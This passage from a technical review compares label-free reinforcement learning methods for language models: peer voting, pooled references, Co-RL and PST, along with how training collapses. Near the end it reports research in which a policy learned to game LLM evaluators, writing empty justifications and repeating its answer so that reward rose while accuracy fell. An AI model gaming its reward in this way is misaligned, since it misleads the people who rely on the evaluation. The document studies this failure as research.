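Another way to do without labels is to infer each reference's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. For two-answer questions and independent errors, let $c_{ij}$ be twice the agreement rate of references $i$ and $j$, minus 1. Then

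$$c_{ij}=(2p_i-1)(2p_j-1),\qquad (2p_1-1)^2=\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

In the pool with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the strong reference agrees with each weak one on 58% of questions, and the weak ones agree with each other on 52%. The formula recovers the correct accuracies from these three rates if the references are better than chance.

The 1979 Dawid–Skene model extends this idea to more voters and more answers. It alternates between estimating the right answers from weighted votes and estimating each voter's error rates from those answers. Weaver, a 2025 method by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, applies similar estimates to models that judge solutions.

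Correlated errors can make the accuracy estimates badly wrong. If the two weak references share a single draw half the time, they agree on 76% of questions instead of 52%. The formula then estimates the strong reference's accuracy at 61% and the weak ones' at 86%. With log-odds weights based on these estimates, the weak pair would outvote the strong reference whenever they agree, and the vote would be right only 69.6% of the time. Methods that assume independence are dangerous for a pool with several closely related models and one unrelated model, because the unrelated model's disagreement looks like inaccuracy. Even a small labelled sample would reveal an error this large.

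### One peer or a pooled vote

Co-RL does not weight its references. In its ring of models, a single peer labels each policy, and the others cannot outvote it. The table compares this with a pooled majority vote on two-answer questions, assuming that models A and B are 80% accurate, model C is 50% accurate, and their errors are independent.

| Policy | Label accuracy in the ring | Label accuracy in the pool |
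| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% (from C) | 80% |
| B | 80% (from A) | 80% |
| C | 80% (from B) | 80% |

The ring concentrates the damage on A. Every model has to label another, so reordering the ring only changes which model is harmed. In the pool, C affects the result only when A and B disagree.

The ring does better than the pool when only one model answers correctly. If A is right and the other two share a wrong answer, the pool gives all three the wrong label, while the ring still gives B the right one. A receives C's wrong label, but this does little harm if A rarely produces that answer. The ring also excludes each model's own vote from the label it receives.

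A designer could combine these advantages by pooling, for each model, only the other models' votes, with log-odds weights. In the example, all three models would then get labels that are 80% accurate, and no model would vote for itself. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues tested this. Yang and colleagues also didn't compare the ring with a pooled vote, and they leave the number and arrangement of models to future work.

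Each three-model run trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with one of three partners. The scores below are averages over the paper's seven benchmarks, and the first two rows come from the run with Qwen3-1.7B.

| Model | Untrained | True answers | Self-vote | Ring of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.4 | 47.3 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.0 | 43.1 | 44.7 |
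| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.1 | 47.2 | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Phi-4-mini-Instruct | 48.7 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct | 36.6 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 40.3 |

Yang and colleagues give only weak evidence for their suggestion that a third model can improve on two. Qwen2.5-3B scored 48.5% with three models, but it also scored 48.5% in the two-model run without rephrased questions. Llama gained 0.8 points over its best two-model run, but nearly all of that came from HumanEval, and it scored slightly lower on all three mathematics benchmarks. Granite's 1.5-point lead over its self-vote also comes mostly from HumanEval, and the self-vote score is from the best checkpoint before that run collapsed.

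### Scaling updates by peer prediction

Feng and colleagues replace the vote with a written answer that one model composes after reading the others. In Peer-Predictive Self-Training (PST), the models answer a question in turn, and each sees the earlier answers. The last response, $y_N$, serves as the combined answer. Each earlier response $y_i$ then gets a score for how much it helps its own model to predict $y_N$ for question $x$:

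$$r_i=\log p(y_N\mid x,y_i)-\log p(y_N\mid x),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{r_i/\tau}}$$

The trainer fine-tunes each model on its own response and multiplies the loss by $\alpha_i$, with $\tau=3$. This weight is 0.27 for a response that makes the combined answer 20 times as likely, 0.5 for one that has no effect, and 0.73 for one that makes it 20 times less likely. The last model trains on $y_N$ at full weight.

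Fine-tuning a model on a response makes that response more likely, so the largest weights reinforce the responses that agree least with the combined answer. An agreement reward instead reinforces the responses that agree most. Feng and colleagues describe the weighting as correcting misaligned responses more strongly, which doesn't fit the formula.

The method worked anyway. The table gives the average accuracy gain, in points, of the three models in the MultiArith example. The comparison method fine-tunes each model on a sampled response that matches a majority vote.

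| Benchmark | PST | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimulEq (simultaneous equations) | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| MATH-500, numerical answers | +2.2 | +0.2 |
| MultiArith | +4.3 | +1.2 |

The strongest model, Qwen, also improved, from 21.4% to 25.5% on SimulEq, although its partners started at only 12% to 13%. This is probably because the models write most of their training responses after reading other answers, which gives them better text to learn from. Feng and colleagues don't report a run with equal weights, so the scores may contribute little. They describe the majority-vote method as pseudo-labelling by self-consistency, which suggests that each vote used only one model's answers. If so, the comparison doesn't show that PST beats a vote pooled across models.

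PST also has one model write the combined answers, regardless of its competence. The order of the models changes at random in each of the five passes through the data, so the weakest model can do this for a whole pass.

### How many references to pool

Liu measured how the accuracy of a vote grows with the number of models, in tests that select answers without training on them. Going from two models to six raised accuracy from 41% to 73% on AIME 2024, but only from 96% to 99% on GSM8K, where there was little room to improve. Taking more samples from one model helped less. Qwen3-235B's accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off after about eight samples and was 43.3% with 32, while four different models with one answer each reached 70.0%.

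Much of that 27-point gap comes from the competence of individual models. A vote over 12 samples from DeepSeek-V3.2 alone, one of the four models, scored 63.3%. Liu's fairer comparison is between mixed panels and the average score of the four models when each is sampled repeatedly. In that comparison, mixing gained 12.5 to 16.7 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, but changed the score by only −0.8 to 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

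Liu also derives a formula for the accuracy of a panel of $M$ models. Its inputs are their average accuracy $a$, their error correlation $\rho$, and the probability $s$ that a wrong model gives the most tempting wrong answer. Each question has its own probability $p$ of a right answer, which follows a beta distribution with mean $a$ and a spread set by $\rho$. If $C$ of the $M$ models are right, the number $T$ that give the tempting answer follows a binomial distribution with $M-C$ trials and probability $s$, and

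$$\text{accuracy}=\sum_{c=1}^{M}\Pr[C=c]\,\Pr[T\le c\mid C=c]$$

Under the formula, adding references eventually stops helping because even a very large panel gets a question right only if $p$ exceeds $(1-p)s$, which means $p>s/(1+s)$. With an average accuracy of 70% and an error correlation of 0.5, the panel's accuracy levels off at about 89% if a fifth of wrong answers coincide and about 73% if they all do.

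Liu used a slightly more detailed version of the formula, with several tempting answers, to predict accuracy on seven benchmarks. The predictions were off by 2.8 points on average. They were too high on both AIME sets, where the predicted accuracies were 75.6% and 53.1% and the actual ones were 70.0% and 43.3%. Liu attributes this to describing difficulty with a single number. Another possible cause is that the formula counts ties as correct, so a panel is counted as correct even if every model gives a different answer and only one is right.

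The inputs require an answer key, but Liu found that a few hundred labelled questions give usable estimates. Such a sample can also show when adding more models would add little. On MMLU-Pro, all four models gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of the questions. A fifth model would help on those questions only if it answered differently and had enough weight to change the result.

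## How the pool affects reward accuracy and collapse during training

Models that make different mistakes before training may not keep doing so when they learn from each other's votes, because the reward favours giving the same answers. Yang and colleagues tracked this in Co-RL by comparing the two models' majority votes on each question. Averaged over their four models, the votes agreed this often at the end of training:

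| Source of the reward | Final agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Self-vote | 100% by definition |
| Second copy | 79.8% |
| Different family | 68.4% |
| Different family, rephrased questions for one model | 60.4% |

Pairs of copies of the same model quickly reached high agreement, while models from different families kept disagreeing on more questions. In a vision-language run with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, agreement also stayed well below 100% while label accuracy rose.

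Some of the remaining disagreement isn't useful because it only reflects a gap in accuracy between the models. After Co-RL, a vote over eight answers was right on 80.0% of MATH-500 questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 62.0% for its partner, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the 3B pair, the figures were 72.8% and 58.8%. Two models with accuracies 18 points apart must disagree on at least 18% of questions. Across the two pairs, this minimum averages 16%, about half of the 31.6% disagreement that Yang and colleagues measured.

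Some of the agreement is also harmful, because the models agree on wrong answers. Both votes can be right at most as often as the weaker model's vote is right, which is about 60% of the time on average. If the training questions are about as hard for the models as MATH-500, at least 8 points of the 68.4% agreement must therefore be shared wrong answers. Before training, single answers from the corresponding base models matched wrongly on only 1.8% and 2.4% of problems. The comparison is rough, because votes coincide more often than single answers do, and the models may do better on questions they have trained on. But it suggests that wrong agreement during training can be several times higher than one would expect from testing single answers.

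Rephrasing problems lowers agreement further, but it could do so without adding any knowledge to the pair. DeepSeek-R1's rewrites mostly turn a problem into a concrete story and roughly double its length. A model may fail the long version of a problem it would solve in the short version.

### Why co-trained references drift together

In Yang and colleagues' theory for two models, training is stable only when both models give the right answer or both give the wrong one. Near 50% accuracy, the gap between the models shrinks at the same rate as their average moves away from 50%. Suppose model A slips to 46% on a question while model B stays at 50%, so their average is 48%. By the time the average is twice as far from 50%, at 46%, the gap has halved from 4 points to 2, which puts A at 45% and B at 47%. B's votes haven't corrected A's slip, and B's accuracy has fallen too.

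In practice, pairs of models stop well short of full agreement, because training is short and because two models that give entirely different wrong answers to a question can keep disagreeing about it indefinitely.

A frozen reference can't collapse along with the policy, but its labels don't improve either. Agreement still increases because the policy moves toward the reference. Once the policy has learned what it can from the correct labels, further training can only make it repeat more of the wrong ones. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-7B finished 1.6 points lower with a frozen 3B teacher than with a co-trained one. A slowly updated copy, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues, is a compromise between a frozen reference and a co-trained one.

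### Label and reward accuracy over a run

Yuan and colleagues measured label accuracy and reward accuracy during RLCCF training and compared the pool with individual self-voting models, using 64 votes per question in both cases. The pool's label accuracy rose steadily. Both of its accuracies stayed above those of the self-voting models and fluctuated less.

Yuan and colleagues show this only in curves smoothed over 50 steps. Training ran for about 260 steps (three passes over 700 questions in batches of 8), so each point averages almost a fifth of the run and could hide a brief failure. The pool also started ahead, with its vote right on 81% of MATH-500 before any training, so a higher curve doesn't by itself show that a pool's labels hold up better over time.

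Co-RL gives more direct evidence about that. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained alone on its own votes, its label accuracy declined as it reinforced wrong majorities. When it trained with Qwen2.5-7B, label accuracy did not decline at any stage of the run. The reference was again the more accurate model from the start (58.6% on MATH-500, against Llama's 49.6%), which explains why label accuracy was higher but not why it didn't decline.

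Reward accuracy can stay high while the errors that matter get worse. *TRUER* (2026) divides reward errors into false positives, which reward a wrong response, and false negatives, which withhold reward from a right one. In a self-vote run of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, false positives made up most of the errors throughout training and 82% in the final part, while overall reward accuracy stayed high.

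In the example with rollouts 7, 7, 7, 3, 2, 9, 5 and 4, the self-vote label 7 produces three false positives and one false negative. If training turns the other wrong answers into 7s, there are seven false positives and one false negative. A reference that answers 8 instead produces only the one false negative. A reference with different mistakes should therefore help mainly by reducing false positives, but neither Yang and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately.

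Averages over questions can also hide losses on individual questions. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through self-vote training with three models. Across the runs it summarizes, the models already solved 44.5% of problems reliably at the start. During training, they learned only 0.7% and got worse on 21.6%.

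The losses were largest for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, where 53.8% of problems got worse. On the problems that got worse or stayed wrong, the right answer won the vote about 58% of the time early in training and almost never in the final third. Yet the model's reported accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If the model had completely stopped giving the right answer on 53.8% of the problems, its accuracy couldn't have exceeded about 46%. So either the model still sometimes solved many of the problems that got worse, or the reported accuracy comes from an earlier checkpoint.

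The timing of the losses matters for a pool, even if their size is uncertain. A reference can help preserve a correct answer only while the policy still produces it, so adding a better reference late in a run may not help.

### Signs of collapse

Yang and colleagues tracked two warning signs, the standard deviation of the rewards and the length of responses. A standard deviation near zero means most questions no longer produce an update.

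RENT, which rewards confident predictions, quickly drove reward variation toward zero on three of the four models and pushed responses to the 3,072-token limit. Accuracy then collapsed. Intuitor showed a milder version of the same pattern. The Co-RL runs kept their reward variation and fairly stable response lengths on all four models.

The self-vote also kept more of its reward variation than RENT did, but its accuracy still fell on the two larger models. Variation in the rewards shows that the policy is still learning something, which may be a wrong answer. Lin and colleagues propose another label-free signal, the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. In their runs, this share peaked and then fell before accuracy dropped. But it also falls when a policy settles on right answers, so a designer can't tell from the fall whether accuracy is about to drop.

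One reason for collapse is that all the questions share the same weights. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models two competing effects of training on them together. Training on each question sharpens its own majority answer, but with $N$ questions each one sharpens only $1/N$ as fast. Any change that pushes many questions in the same direction gets reinforced on all of them, at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$. With few questions, each answer settles before this common push becomes large, but with many, the push becomes large first and the policy may start to give the same answer to every question.

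The critical number of questions falls with the square of the coupling between them, so doubling the coupling cuts it to about a quarter. Ding also trained a small Transformer with a label-free reward. Removing the shared direction from its updates prevented collapse entirely, and restoring that direction brought collapse back.

Ding's analysis concerns a model that votes on its own labels, but it suggests why a second model helps. A new behavior in the policy can change a co-trained partner's labels only after the partner has learned it too. Co-training would therefore delay collapse but not necessarily prevent it.

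### A 22-point gap and a two-point gain

At the end of training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were each about 22 points more accurate on MATH-500 with Co-RL than with self-votes. Yet over seven benchmarks and four models, Co-RL's average lead is only 1.9 points, even with rephrased questions. The MATH-500 scores in the main results show that averaging over more benchmarks isn't the explanation:

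| Model | Untrained | Self-vote | Co-RL with rephrasing | Lead in the main results | Lead at the end of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6 | 74.4 | 76.4 | 2.0 | about 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.0 | 55.6 | 4.6 | about 22 |

If the Co-RL scores come from the end of training, self-voting must have ended at about 54% for Qwen and 34% for Llama, below both untrained models. The self-vote scores in the main results are about 17 to 20 points higher, so they almost certainly come from checkpoints saved before the decline. Yang and colleagues report using the best checkpoint before collapse only for Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, and they don't give a general rule for choosing checkpoints. The self-vote average of 54.9% for Qwen2.5-7B is therefore probably a fairer baseline than the collapse of that run would suggest.

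Co-RL would gain a designer about 2 points over a self-vote run stopped at the right moment, but finding that moment normally takes labelled questions. If the designer can't find it, the gain would be far larger, at least on the two larger models, since self-votes didn't collapse on the two 3B models. Yang and colleagues observed the collapse in curves of accuracy on MATH-500 itself. If they also used these curves to choose checkpoints, the reported MATH-500 scores are somewhat too high.

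Stopping a run at its best checkpoint can still leave the model worse than before training. Yuan and colleagues report Intuitor's best checkpoints because its runs repeatedly collapsed. Even so, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with Intuitor scores 2.2% over four benchmarks, compared with 23.7% for the untrained model.

With the larger vision-language models, Co-RL again helped most where self-voting collapsed. On the open-r1 training set, self-voting lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 51.9% to 48.0%, while Co-RL with InternVL3.5-8B raised it to 54.4%, 6.5 points above self-voting. In the other three comparisons with these two models, Co-RL's lead over self-voting ranged from −0.2 to +1.5 points.

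The size of the gap may also depend on training settings. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ for the language models, but lowered it to $1\times10^{-6}$ for Intuitor on Qwen2.5-7B. They don't mention a similar change for the self-vote, which collapsed on the same model. A lower rate might have delayed that collapse.

None of these runs was long. Two passes through part of the MATH dataset, which has 12,500 problems in total, take fewer than 200 steps at 128 questions per step. In experiments by He and colleagues, the most stable self-vote setting lasted about 1,000 steps. Co-RL clearly outlasted the self-vote under Co-RL's own settings, but we don't know whether it would outlast a carefully tuned self-vote.

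### Does variety cause the gain?

Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 (p = 0.002) between lower final agreement and a larger gain over the self-vote, based on twelve results from four models under three designs. They used a repeated-measures correlation, which removes each model's own average and so tests whether a given model gains more under the designs that lead to less agreement.

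The weakness is that each design adds a source of variety to the one before, so agreement falls with each step. Anything else that improves from one design to the next would correlate with agreement just as well. The table gives the gains in points over self-voting for the two 3B models.

| Design | Final agreement, four-model average | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
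| Second copy | 79.8% | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| Different family | 68.4% | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Different family, rephrased questions | 60.4% | +2.0 | +0.8 |

Numbering the designs 1, 2 and 3, with no information about agreement, gives a repeated-measures correlation of 0.83 with these six gains. So the reported correlation of 0.88 adds little to the observation that the later designs did better on average.

The twelve results aren't fully independent either. Two models that train together share one agreement rate, and a lucky run for one can improve the other's labels. Rephrasing also adds a different kind of variety than a new model family does, and it may help by giving a model more varied training text, regardless of its effect on agreement. A better test would compare several equally accurate partners for one policy and check whether those that disagree with it more lead to larger gains.

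On the two 3B models, adding a second copy improves on the self-vote by an average of 0.5 points, a different family adds 0.4 more, and rephrasing adds another 0.5. Each of these gains is small enough to be due to chance.

Stability seems to depend mostly on having any second model, and a second copy of the same model may be enough to prevent collapse in runs as long as those of Yang and colleagues. They describe collapse only for rewards from a single model, and their comparison for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct includes a run with a second copy. The partner from a different family gave higher accuracy than the copy for most of training, but it was also the stronger model.

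Some of the benefit is available without a second model. Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, reduces the reward when a question's majority answer is unstable, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and skips some updates on questions where one answer has beaten competing ones. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, it beat ordinary self-voting by 5.1 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 3.2 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 2.1 for Qwen3-4B. They trained on the test questions themselves, so these gains aren't directly comparable with Co-RL's, but a fair test of a reference pool should compare it with self-voting that has similar safeguards.

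### When different families share a weakness

Models from different families can start out with the same wrong answer, and training on each other's votes won't remove it. Liu counted the questions on which four models from different developers all gave the same wrong answer. These made up at most 0.4% of MATH-500 (2 of 500 problems), 4% of OlympiadBench and 3% of GPQA.

Two of the six GPQA cases were grading errors. In one of the remaining cases, all four models gave an enthalpy of formation as 1,900 kJ per mole, while the answer key had 11.44 kJ per gram. In another, all four calculated that a particle would make 2,500 revolutions in a synchrocyclotron, while the key had 3,536. These two counts differ by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so the models more likely shared an assumption than made four separate mistakes.

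Training only on unanimous labels would keep the errors that all the models share. Liu's four models all agreed on 85% of MATH-500 questions, and their shared answer was right 99.5% of the time. On GPQA they all agreed on 13% of questions, and that answer was right only 76.9% of the time.

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues report a run in which voters from different families converged on a new shared error, but neither group counted shared wrong answers during training. The clearest example of a mixed pool failing over a long run used a reward based on judgments. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had an evaluator model read each solution and answer "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability of "Yes".

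With Qwen3-4B-Base as both the policy and the evaluator, accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward used true answers. Rentschler and Roberts then changed one role at a time. Accuracy varied widely across policies when a frozen Qwen3-4B-Base was the evaluator, but less across evaluators when Qwen3-4B-Base was the policy, even though the evaluators came from several families. An evaluator updated along with the policy did about as well as a frozen copy of the starting model.

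This result is evidence against putting much effort into choosing the reference, at least for short runs on easy questions. It may reflect how readily Qwen models improve under almost any reward. Gorbett and Shirazi point to earlier work in which Qwen-Math models improved even with random rewards. On school-level problems, a weak model may also work well enough as an evaluator even if it wouldn't as a voter.

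The choice of evaluator mattered more later in training. With SmolLM3-3B or Gemma-3-4B as the evaluator, accuracy peaked and then declined. When Rentschler and Roberts extended training with Qwen3-4B-Base judging its own solutions, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write empty justifications, such as calling its answer the only logical conclusion, and to repeat its final answer over and over.

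They next tried a mixed pool of evaluators, consisting of the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and averaged their log-probabilities. This rule is fairly strict, because a single very low probability greatly reduces the reward. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average is −1.16, worse than the −0.69 that a solution earns when all four give it 50%. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy found empty arguments that most of the evaluators accepted, even though three of the four evaluators were frozen and each came from a different developer.

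Voting references are safe from this trick because they don't take the policy's response as input. Co-trained voters can still drift toward the same wrong answers. A likelihood reward depends on the policy's text, and Gorbett and Shirazi's runs were too short to show whether a policy eventually learns to exploit it.

A small number of true answers helped more than the additional evaluators did. Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer on a fraction of the training questions. When they did this for 10% of the questions, accuracy stayed stable in the extended run, and with 1% it declined only slightly. One likely reason is that an evaluator given the correct answer assigns a wrong solution a very low log-probability, so even a few of these questions produce large penalties. A vote-based reward is always 0 or 1, so 1% of true labels might do less to stabilize it.
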